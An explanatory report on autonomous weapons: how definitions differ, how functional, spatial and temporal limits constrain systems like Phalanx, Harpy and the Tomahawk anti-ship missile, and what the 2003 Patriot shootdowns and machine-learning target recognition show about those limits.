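# Limits on the Tasks, Area and Duration of Autonomous Weapons, and Whether Future Systems Will Lack Them

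## What an autonomous weapon is and what can limit it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for more than forty years. Perhaps the best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to shoot down airborne threats such as incoming missiles. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). During an engagement, the gun searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, without operator input. Other autonomous weapons fly, such as the loitering munition, an expendable weapon that waits over an area until its sensors find a target and then attacks it.

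Most of these weapons do one narrow job in a small area for a short time, and much of the dispute about them is over whether that will stay true. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to them. It requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. States discuss possible further rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, whose parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS, or GGE) does the detailed work. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the treaty's Review Conference gave the GGE a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 in November 2026 and left open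 whether the result will be legally binding.

### Selecting and attacking

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets, its two critical functions, without human intervention. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks each target and decides on each strike. An autonomous weapon can be fairly simple and does not need artificial intelligence.

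The word "select" can overstate what the machine does. In the usual arrangement, as Sari describes it, people define a target profile in advance (the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target), and the weapon compares what its sensors pick up with that profile. For example, an operator might send a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain description, and the weapon then finds a particular vehicle that fits. Sari points out that existing definitions do not settle whether the machine selects that target alone or together with the operator, and favours the second view. Either way, the person chooses a category and the machine finds a specific target within it, so the person may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. Limits on targets, area and time reduce this uncertainty by narrowing the set of things the weapon could come across.

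### Three wordings

The US Department of Defense, in the 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive also applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, as the text annotated by the think tank CNAS (2023) shows. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with international humanitarian law (IHL), similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention.

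The GGE's 2026 report covers only *lethal* autonomous weapons. It adds identifying targets to selecting and engaging them, and describes a system capable of doing all this "in a way that results in loss of life" (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A June 2026 draft did not include that phrase. Before the text was adopted, the Chair of the GGE put on record a reading that also covers weapons not built for killing. In the automatic United Nations transcript of that session, he explains that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and that a system's purpose or primary function is irrelevant. The GGE had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. Lundgren and Wood think that such capability wording covers far too much. A system built to hit only objects can still kill, for example when debris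 from what it shoots down lands on an inhabited area.

Interceptors like the Phalanx therefore fall within all three wordings. So do anti-radiation weapons, which home in on radar emissions, at least when users specify only a class of radars and leave the weapon to find one. Mines are harder to classify. Nobody intervenes between the laying of a mine and its explosion, and Lundgren and Wood accept that the broad definition covers even landmines, but it seems a stretch to say that a pressure plate selects anything. The 2012 US directive avoided the problem by excluding mines, and a separate protocol to the CCW deals with them.

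Lundgren and Wood complain that such a broad definition could cover both a missile-armed drone and a chatbot that posts propaganda aimed at foreign internet users. The alternative is to require more of the machine. Until recently, Britain reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This allowed the British government to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons, which was true under its own definition but gave the public little information about the weapons it did have. The broad definition is more useful for a question about limits because it sets no condition on task, area or duration. It covers a ship's gun and would also cover a machine that hunted for months across a continent, and these two differ almost entirely in their limits.

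### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often describe a person as in, on or out of the loop. A person is *in* the loop when the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that the person has selected. A person is *on* the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it, as with many defences against rockets and missiles. A person is *out of* the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement, as some loitering munitions do.

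The labels are less clear-cut than they seem. At a meeting convened by the ICRC (2014), a speaker explaining the US categories classed homing munitions as in the loop, including those that fly to a location and search there for a pre-programmed category of target, such as tanks. The speaker classed loitering munitions that search an area for radars as out of the loop. Both kinds search for any member of a class, but they seem to differ in how widely and how long they search, and so in how well the person who launches them knows what they will find.

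According to the GGE's Chair, targets are a "specific group" if the people planning the attack have identified a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system finds the members, the system remains within the GGE's definition. This distinction is clear enough at the two extremes, but it is less clear how to classify a single munition that could be used either way, because the Chair also tied the definition to capability.

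### What the experts found in 2014

The ICRC's meeting took place in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014, with representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts. The speakers on existing weapons reported that some already had autonomy in their critical functions, and that armed forces confined these weapons in three respects:

- **Task.** The weapons mostly had defensive jobs, such as stopping rocket attacks, or offensive jobs against specific installations such as radars.
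- **Type of target.** They attacked mainly vehicles and other objects, and seldom people. The speakers mentioned an exception, the "sentry weapons" that guard a position and have an autonomous mode for use against people.
- **Context.** Their users kept them to simple and predictable settings, at sea or on land away from populated areas, and usually in fixed positions.

This is good evidence of practice in 2014, with two reservations. Governments classify much of what they develop, and one speaker said that outsiders could not easily tell how much interest there was in automating the critical functions. The finding also doesn't explain why the weapons had such narrow uses. This was partly because the robots of the day could manage only single, simple tasks, perceived little of their surroundings and coped badly with surprises. But it was also partly a choice, since another speaker said that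 a developer could already have built a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets if the developer or user accepted a high rate of failures and accidents. Sari, writing in 2026, still describes weapons used primarily against missiles, military aircraft and similar targets, in places where civilians are mostly absent, but expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and settings.

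The participants also listed nine factors that militaries weigh when they judge how much autonomy is acceptable in a weapon: the type of task; the type of target; the type of force, since jamming a radio is less serious than blowing something up; the context of use; how easily the weapon can tell targets apart in that context; how people interact with the weapon and oversee it; its freedom to move in space (fixed or mobile, in a narrow or wide area); the time frame of its action (at one specific point in time or over a longer period); and how predictable and reliable it is, and hence how far people trust it. They gave no weights or thresholds, so the list doesn't settle how much autonomy a commander should accept.

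### Three kinds of limit, four sources

Three kinds of limit appear in that list. A functional limit restricts the tasks a weapon performs and the kinds of target it may attack. An anti-radiation missile, for example, attacks only radar emitters. A spatial limit restricts the area in which a weapon may search and attack, and this limit is severe for a gun bolted to a ship's deck. A temporal limit restricts how long after activation the weapon may search and attack. For example, a loitering munition may destroy itself if it finds no target within an hour.

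Each kind of limit can come from any of four sources. Some limits are physical and come from the weapon's fuel, range or sensors. Designers build in others, such as a timer or a coded boundary, to prevent the weapon from doing something it could otherwise do. A commander can set limits for a mission by specifying the targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.

The law also sets limits. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, states that IHL places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, and none on machines. A legal limit therefore stops a weapon only if a person turns it into an order, code or hardware. Legal limits can still be detailed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which opposes any blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons, accepts that the duty to distinguish civilians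 from military targets limits when and where armed forces may deploy them. The GGE's draft of July 2026 would prohibit any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, a rule that ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) connects to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

An imaginary case shows how far the four sources can come apart. Suppose a commander launches a battery-powered loitering munition that hunts radars, with these limits:

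| Source | Targets | Area | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Anything that emits radar | 300 km from the launcher | 6 hours of battery |
| Built in | 12 radar types in its library | 100 km from the launcher | A timer ends the search after 3 hours |
| Set for the mission | 2 of the 12 types | A box 10 km by 10 km | 40 minutes |
| Legal | Military objectives only | Where expected civilian harm is not excessive | While the judgments made at launch still hold |

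This weapon can search for six hours on its battery, three hours under its timer and forty minutes under the commander's order. The law sets no fixed time limit. Twenty minutes into the flight, the commander may learn that the enemy has moved one of the radars into the grounds of a hospital. If the expected harm to patients is now excessive, the law requires her to call off the attack, even though the battery, the timer and her own order all allow another twenty minutes. She can do so only if she has a working link to the munition.

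Suppose engineers fit a battery that lasts twice as long. The physical limit on duration rises to twelve hours, and the weapon's reach grows with it. Nothing else in the table changes, so the timer still ends the search after three hours. A buyer who has paid for twelve hours of flight may, however, push for more than three hours of searching.

A software update, by contrast, could lengthen the timer, push out the coded boundary and add thirty radar types to the library without anyone touching the airframe, but it could not add an hour of battery life. The commander's forty-minute limit would still apply, provided that the new software kept to the parameters she entered. The December 2025 draft addresses that risk with a measure to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The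 commander herself can enter different parameters tomorrow without any engineering work.

The legal limits still apply after both changes. They may restrict the weapon's use more than before, because the people responsible will find it harder to anticipate the effects of a weapon that searches longer, over a larger area, for more kinds of radar. The same draft calls for checking compliance with IHL whenever a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

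How well the physical limit on targets would survive a software update depends on the sensor. A receiver that picks up only radar emissions will not find a parked truck, whatever software it uses. A camera picks up trucks, buses and people alike, so if a munition with a camera attacks only tanks, that may be because its software can recognize nothing else. That limit holds for as long as the munition runs its current software, but new software could remove it.

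## Limits on tasks and targets

A weapon's sensors and software limit its attacks to things that match its target profile, a set of sensor readings. These may be readings of heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A landmine has about the simplest profile possible, a weight on a plate. Most other weapons combine several readings, and what they attack depends on which readings the designers chose and how wide a range they allowed for each.

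### How a weapon matches a target

The Phalanx gun is a good place to start because its profile is short. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe the steps that such guns go through:

1. The radar sends out radio signals and picks up the reflections from objects around the ship.
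2. A computer works out from the reflections where each object is, how fast it is moving and where it is heading.
3. The computer compares these values with the profile. Is the object coming closer? Would it hit the ship if it kept to its predicted path? Does its speed lie between a lower and an upper limit?
4. If several objects pass, the computer ranks them, usually with the most imminent threat first.
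5. The gun fires at the first object on the list, unless the operator stops it or has chosen a mode that requires approval for each engagement.

As an invented example, suppose the lower and upper speed limits are 150 and 1,000 metres per second. An object 4 km away that approaches on a collision course at 300 metres per second passes all three tests and would arrive in about 13 seconds. An airliner that will pass 5 km to one side fails the second test. A friendly jet that dives towards the ship at 300 metres per second passes all three, because none of the tests concerns what the object is.

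Many larger air defence systems guard against this mistake with identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Few close-in guns have it. IFF can also confirm only friends, because an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a civilian aircraft or a friend with broken equipment. Crews therefore usually give their systems the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and set zones where it is safe to fire.

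Phalanx crews can also adjust the speed limits by hand, so a commander can replace a limit that the designer set in the profile.

Other weapons compare more complicated readings with a stored library. Target recognition software has worked this way since the 1970s, and it typically recognizes a tank by its shape and height and a submarine by its sound. For Norway's Naval Strike Missile, people use photographs of ships to build silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models. The missile compares these with the image from its infrared sensor to determine a ship's class. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, says the chance of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero.

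To train image recognition software, by contrast, developers label a large number of pictures "tank" or "not a tank" and run an algorithm that adjusts the software's internal values until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The software then gives each new picture a score, and the weapon treats the object as a target if the score is above some threshold. Anyone can read the threshold, but nobody has written down what raises or lowers the score. Engineers therefore can't list the pictures the software will ignore, although they can say exactly which speeds Phalanx will ignore.

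### Task, target class and freedom to revise

People may call a weapon narrow because it has only one task, such as defending a ship, because it attacks only one class of target, such as missiles, or because neither its task nor its targets can change during a mission. A weapon can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another.

An active protection system, which defends a tank against incoming rockets and missiles, is tightly limited in task, area and duration. Its sensors detect a projectile, its computer checks the speed and trajectory much as Phalanx does, and it fires a rocket or a shotgun-like blast at the projectile. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 models, all designed to do this without human approval, because no person could react in time. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres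 away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. The crew can override the system or shut it down, but cannot assess each shot. Although the target profile limits what the system aims at, many models use explosive rounds that endanger soldiers and civilians near the tank. Concern about this danger seems to have helped keep the US military from adopting such a system by 2017.

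A sentry gun also has a defensive task, but its target class is people. The South Korean company DODAAM says that its Super aEgis II can detect a person 3 km away in daylight. Like other sentry guns, it relies mainly on heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. DODAAM originally designed the gun to carry out the whole process by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective customers feared mistakes, so the company added two modes. In one, an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire. In the other, an operator supervises and can override the gun. According to DODAAM, all its users at the time had chosen the password mode. An owner could therefore let the gun attack people by itself by changing a setting, which may help explain why the ICRC, rather than relying on good practice, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

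The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a preset area for enemy radars, has an offensive task and a narrow target class. A newer version can hold several pre-programmed scenarios. If it cannot find its preferred targets, it moves on to secondary ones, but people choose both sets of targets, and the rule for moving between them, before launch. A related munition, the Harop, can also use optical and infrared sensors to search for armoured vehicles. For these targets, its users seem to prefer a mode that lets an operator abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Armed forces apparently trust a target profile based on radar emissions more than one based on images.

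Who can revise the limits depends on the weapon. A Phalanx crew can change the speed limits, and a Super aEgis owner can change the mode. The Aegis system on US warships can carry out both offensive and defensive missions, but its users reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and a new order could change that. People make all of these changes, whereas a weapon that learned new target signatures after deployment would be revising its own profile. As of 2017, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, existing target recognition software could not do this.

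### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at incoming aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its batteries had a defensive task during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the object's IFF, received no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

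The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the British inquiry, lists the target profile among eight contributory factors. The criteria in the Patriot computer covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft's IFF also had a fault, probably a power failure not shown in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded it.

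Tighter criteria based on Iraq's known missiles could have let through a missile that intelligence services didn't know about, and the battery's crew might then have died instead. Whoever set the broad criteria, knowingly or not, accepted more false matches in return for fewer missed missiles.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on 2 April. US Central Command found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the command's published summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft. The three groups' agreement probably gave less assurance than it seemed to, because the command centre was acting on the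 batteries' reports.

People decided to fire in these cases, so they are not examples of a machine killing by mistake. The British summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but it means that the battery lacked its full communications links with headquarters. The necessary equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than it should have had.

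The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, nevertheless concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, as SpaceNews reported. The two accounts are compatible, because a person who sees little more than a symbol for an incoming missile can approve the shot without adding much of a check. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

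The narrow task may even have made things worse. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Ding (2024) points to earlier decisions about the software by senior procurement officials and contractors, while accepting that human error played a part.

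The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war. This fits the count in Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, according to which Patriot apparently shot down two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. That is a poor record, but it is a share of engagements. The risk to each friendly aircraft that flew past a battery must have been far lower.

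More human judgment would not always have helped, either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was a descending combat aircraft, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly detected that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. Limiting the weapon to a defensive task did not prevent this error, or the earlier one in which the Tornado's attackers accepted a wrong classification.

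### Military objectives by nature

Patriot hit the wrong kind of object. But even a strike on the kind of object in a weapon's target profile can be unlawful, because its legality depends on facts that the profile leaves out.

Under IHL, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use if troops are sleeping there.

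A truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is doing so. The same truck may carry vegetables a week later, but its shape, engine heat and top speed will not have changed. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for repurposed utility trucks would be highly likely to attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. It says a merchant ship is less likely to set off a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of military submarine.

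Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Azerbaijan used the Harop to hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, including a bus full of volunteers, and reportedly kept an operator in the loop. Whether the bus was a lawful target depended on who was inside and what they were doing. An autonomous weapon with "bus" in its target profile could not have determined either, so an operator would have had to supply that information.

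For this reason the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as military radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships. The status of these objects is less likely to change between when a person activates the weapon and when it strikes, and they are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. The ICRC (2026) repeated the proposal in August, asking states to add such a restriction to the GGE's draft.

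The proposal would rule out some attacks that are lawful today. If a column of requisitioned trucks were carrying ammunition at night on a road that the army had closed to civilians, a commander might be quite sure that every truck there was a military objective. The restriction would still prevent her from attacking them with an autonomous weapon. She could use a weapon whose operator chose each truck, provided that she had enough operators and a working link. Whether losing the autonomous option is acceptable depends partly on how often, and for how long, commanders can be that sure. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law already implies.

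The restriction would also leave some problems unsolved. A military radar on a hospital roof is still a military objective by nature, so an anti-radar munition would be correct to match it to its target profile, even if the expected harm to patients made the attack unlawful. The radar's emissions don't show what is beneath the antenna. The ICRC therefore combines its restriction on targets with others, including one that would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The restriction on targets would not prevent friendly fire either, because British Tornados and Iraqi warplanes are both military aircraft.

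### What machine learning changes

Traditional recognition software needs somebody to describe what the target looks like to a sensor. This is feasible for a missile or a tank but very hard for "a pickup truck with a mounted machine gun", which comes in many versions. With machine learning, developers who have enough labelled pictures can instead train software to recognize a class that they could not define in rules, so autonomous weapons could attack more kinds of target.

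Learned target profiles are harder to test because they lack clear boundaries. In the invented Phalanx example, a tester can check the lower speed limit by simulating objects at 149 and 151 metres per second and seeing whether the system ignores the first and accepts the second. A learned profile for trucks has no such limit to check. Covering 20 types of truck, seen from 12 angles, in 5 kinds of weather, against 4 backgrounds and with 3 degrees of concealment would take 14,400 combinations, and the enemy can create more by repainting a truck. Testing can still estimate how often the recognizer errs in conditions like those sampled, but it gives much less assurance about conditions that nobody thought to sample.

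Even when a weapon's recognizer has a low error rate, many of its targets may be civilian. A recognizer might correctly accept 99 per cent of military trucks and wrongly accept only 1 per cent of civilian ones. In an area with 5 military trucks and 500 civilian trucks, it would accept about 5 of each, so about half of the weapon's targets would be civilian. In an area with no civilian trucks, it would make no such mistakes. Error rates from tests are therefore of little use in judging a weapon's safety unless one also knows where an armed force will use it.

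Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that machine learning for target recognition was still experimental. Developers lacked images of many kinds of target, especially people, and existing collections were often classified. Older software produced significantly more false detections in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. By October 2025 the ICRC was listing the rapid integration of AI into targeting, and a widening range of targets, among trends in military interest and investment. It gave no error rates, so its account doesn't show how well the software performs.

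The ICRC's legal objection is that users must be able to understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do. It considers weapons that incorporate machine learning unlikely to meet this requirement, and is especially concerned about those whose functioning can change after an attack has begun. The objection seems much more persuasive for weapons that can change in this way than for software that developers train, freeze and then test. Frozen software doesn't change between testing and use, so a commander can at least ask how it performed in conditions like hers. If the software kept learning during the mission, the test results would apply to a version the weapon was no longer running. The ICRC considers a new legal review obligatory after such a change, and this would also be hard to carry out during the mission.

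Better recognition would help less with the problem of the requisitioned truck. A camera can identify a vehicle as a truck of a certain make, and perhaps show that it has a canvas cover and is driving towards the front. If the cover is closed, the picture will look much the same whether the truck is carrying soldiers or refugees.

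## Limits on area

A spatial limit can help because the people planning an attack can find out what else is in a small area and keep the weapon away from places they know little about. If no refugees could be on a road, for example, it matters much less that a camera can't see under a truck's canvas cover.

### Range and search area

Manufacturers usually publish a weapon's range, which is how far it can travel, but the area it may search is a separate limit. The imaginary radar-hunting munition described earlier can travel 300 km from its launcher, so it could reach any point in a circle of about 283,000 square kilometres. The commander allows it to search only a box of 10 km by 10 km, or 100 square kilometres. Its receiver can detect radars up to 3 km away, so it covers about 28 square kilometres at any moment. Its explosion can injure people within 50 metres, an area of less than a hundredth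 of a square kilometre.

The limit on area is the commander's box. The other quantities still matter, because a munition that hits a radar 10 metres inside the edge of the box can injure people 40 metres outside it.

A weapon can have a long range but search only a small area. The US Army designed its ATACMS missile to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles (about 300 km), according to CNAS (2021), but people chose the group of vehicles in which the submunitions would look for targets. A weapon can also stay in one place and threaten a large area. The American CAPTOR mine stayed moored to the seabed until it detected a target, then released a torpedo with a range of 8,000 yards, or just over 7 km. A single CAPTOR therefore threatened nearly 170 square kilometres of sea, far more than an ordinary naval mine, which a ship has to pass over to set off.

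### From fixed guns to searching munitions

A fixed gun has the simplest spatial limit, because it can attack only what comes within range of its sensors and ammunition. Its owners can survey that ground, fence it and put up signs. Kayser (2021) notes in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* that the operators of older weapons of this kind were often close by.

A gun on a ship also covers only a small area, but that area moves with the ship. If the ship sails from the open ocean into a busy harbour, the gun's range stays the same, but fishing boats and airliners may now be within it. The crew has to change the gun's mode or settings to account for this. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) notes that one advantage of having people on board is that they can physically disable a weapon that doesn't respond to their commands.

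A homing munition can travel much further, but people normally send it to a target they already know about. In one mode, the Harpoon anti-ship missile keeps its seeker (the sensor that finds the target) off until it reaches a chosen location, so it can fly past other ships without attacking them. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an anti-tank bomb, scatters forty small projectiles over several acres, and each has only a few seconds to detect a vehicle beneath it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes both weapons in *Army of None* and points out that whoever launches the bomb must know that tanks are there at that moment.

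Other munitions go to an area and look for targets there. Most of them loiter, but some are fast missiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that operators assign Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile an area rather than a specific target, after assessing whether friendly forces or civilians there would be at risk. Brimstone then searches for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings.

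The table compares a homing missile with three weapons that search for targets. The figures come from *Army of None*, Kayser and the U.S. Naval Institute, except for the range of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which comes from *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020) on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. Some figures are simple conversions or calculations from published values.

| Weapon | Speed | Range | Time in the air | What its users need to know at launch |
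|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM (anti-radar missile) | Over 1,200 km/h | Over 90 km | About 4.5 minutes | Where a particular radar is |
| Mini Harpy | 100–160 km/h while loitering | 100 km | 2 hours | Where radars may appear |
| Harpy | About 200 km/h on average | 500 km | 2.5 hours | Where radars may appear |
| TASM | About 900 km/h | 830 km, or about 460 km if it has to search | Just under an hour | Roughly where a ship is |

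The size of the search area is missing from the table because users set it for each mission.

### The Harpy

Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used anti-radar missiles and decoy drones together with great success against air defences. It has sold the munition to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

The Harpy flies to its preset area using satellite coordinates or along a programmed route, and only then switches on its seeker. It dives onto a radar that matches its target profile, and no person approves that specific target. Like most loitering munitions, it is built to destroy itself if it finds no target.

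HARM also attacks radars, so the two weapons have much the same functional limit. But HARM flies so briefly that a crew would waste it by firing without a known radar to aim at. The person who launches a Harpy instead decides to destroy any suitable radar that is transmitting within a certain area over the next couple of hours. The limit on area therefore has to help restrict what the Harpy attacks, as a located target does for HARM. Whoever draws the boundary has to consider every radar that could be switched on inside it, including ones the enemy has not yet moved there.

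*Army of None* describes the Harpy as covering up to 500 km of ground, which is a distance rather than an area. If the seeker could detect radars 10 km to either side (an invented figure), a straight flight of 500 km would cover a strip of 10,000 square kilometres. If the commander confined the same munition to a box of 100 square kilometres, it would pass over the same ground repeatedly. The repeated passes would still be useful, because a radar that is off during one pass may be on during the next.

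### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy introduced the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983 to hit Soviet ships far beyond the horizon, where its own ships' sensors could not detect them. A patrol aircraft, satellite or other distant sensor would report an enemy ship, and the crew would fire towards where they expected it to be.

A warship at 30 knots covers about 28 km in the half-hour that TASM needs to fly 460 km, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres when the missile arrives. If the report of the ship's position was already an hour old at launch, the ship could have travelled 83 km. Because the time has tripled, the circle would be nine times as large, at about 21,800 square kilometres, which is slightly larger than Wales. Naval Gazing, which takes most of its details on targeting from Norman Friedman's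 book *Network-Centric Warfare*, reports that the Navy had cut the usual delay between sensor and shooter from several hours in the early 1970s to less than an hour.

The Navy dealt with the remaining uncertainty about the target's position by letting the missile search. According to the reference entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, TASM began flying a winding path some distance before the expected position, listened for enemy radar emissions and used its own radar to lock on to a target. Even if the crew had one ship in mind, the missile could attack another. Scharre calls TASM the first operational fully autonomous weapon.

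Searching a larger area made TASM more likely to find its target, but also more likely to come across something else. Naval Gazing describes a simulation from the 1980s in which 139 missiles produced the following results:

- 17 hit the intended ship.
- 53 hit other enemy ships.
- 8 hit neutral ships.

The remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended ship, but only 12 per cent did. About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many neutral ships the simulation included. Eight hits would be far worse among ten neutral ships than among a thousand.

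Doubts about the missile began before it entered service. In February 1981 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, called for a reassessment of whether TASM would meet a priority need and an assessment of how well the Navy could target ships over the horizon (*Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, 1981). A 1985 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine asked whether crews would know if friendly or neutral ships were close to the target. An article from the Naval Submarine League put the missile's usable range at under 50 miles (80 km) for submarines without outside targeting data.

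The Navy retired TASM in 1994 without ever firing it in combat. Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that crews were unsure how the situation would change while it was in flight. TASM could not reliably tell an enemy warship from a merchant ship in its path. Commanders might have accepted this in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but they were unlikely to get permission to fire in a lesser conflict. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also did not want to waste an expensive missile on an area with no enemy in it.

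Other accounts stress different reasons. A 2016 U.S. Naval Institute article blames the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away, and the distance a fast ship could cover before a subsonic missile arrived. Naval Gazing adds that the Navy quickly discarded TASM once the Cold War ended and converted the missiles to attack land targets. Uncertainty about what else was in the search area clearly made officers reluctant to use TASM, and it probably contributed to the missile's retirement too. But McGrath's recollection is better evidence of why officers hesitated to fire the missile than of why the Navy retired it, and the Soviet fleet it was meant to sink was no longer much of a threat.

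McGrath wanted a future missile to have a data link rather than more autonomy. If a crew can send the missile the target's latest position, the missile has much less sea to search.

### How a weapon keeps to its area

The commander's box usually reaches the weapon as a list of coordinates. The weapon's computer repeatedly estimates the weapon's position, checks whether it is inside the boundary, and allows an attack only if it is. Users may also be able to mark places inside the boundary, such as schools and hospitals, that the weapon must not strike.

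*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes fail-safe mechanisms that make a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a specific place if it crosses the boundary or malfunctions. The best response depends on the weapon. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air the way a ground vehicle can stop on the ground, and a munition that destroys itself drops debris on whatever is below.

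The weapon and its target can also be on different sides of the boundary. A munition just inside the boundary may detect a radar several kilometres outside it. To keep attacks within the boundary, the munition's computer needs to estimate where the radar is, which may be difficult if the seeker can measure the direction of a signal but not the distance to its source.

A limit on area depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. Satellite navigation calculates position from radio signals. Inertial navigation starts from a known position and adds up every measured acceleration and turn, so small errors accumulate during the flight. Some missiles, including Tomahawks made for land targets, correct these errors by comparing the ground with stored maps, but this method does not work over water.

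Suppose a munition is confined to a 10 km by 10 km box, but it loses its satellite signal and its estimated position could be wrong by up to 2 km. It could then be up to 2 km outside the box, so the area in which it could attack grows from 100 to about 193 square kilometres. The designers could prevent this by having the munition stay 2 km inside the edge, but then it could use only 36 square kilometres of the box, and less as the error grew. They could also have it abort the mission once the possible error passed some threshold.

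These precautions work only if the computer can detect that its position is uncertain. Jamming of the satellite signal is fairly easy to detect. But if an enemy transmits a convincing false signal, the computer may calculate that the munition is in the middle of the box when it is over a town. A boundary set in software is therefore less dependable than the range limit of a gun bolted to a deck, which doesn't depend on any estimate of position.

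### Why square kilometres are not enough

Even if a weapon stays within its permitted area, the danger it poses depends on how many people are there and where they are, not just on the area's size. A hundred square kilometres of open ocean may contain no ships at all. The same area of desert may be empty apart from a road and a well, with nearly everyone close to one or the other. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, that area would contain a million people.

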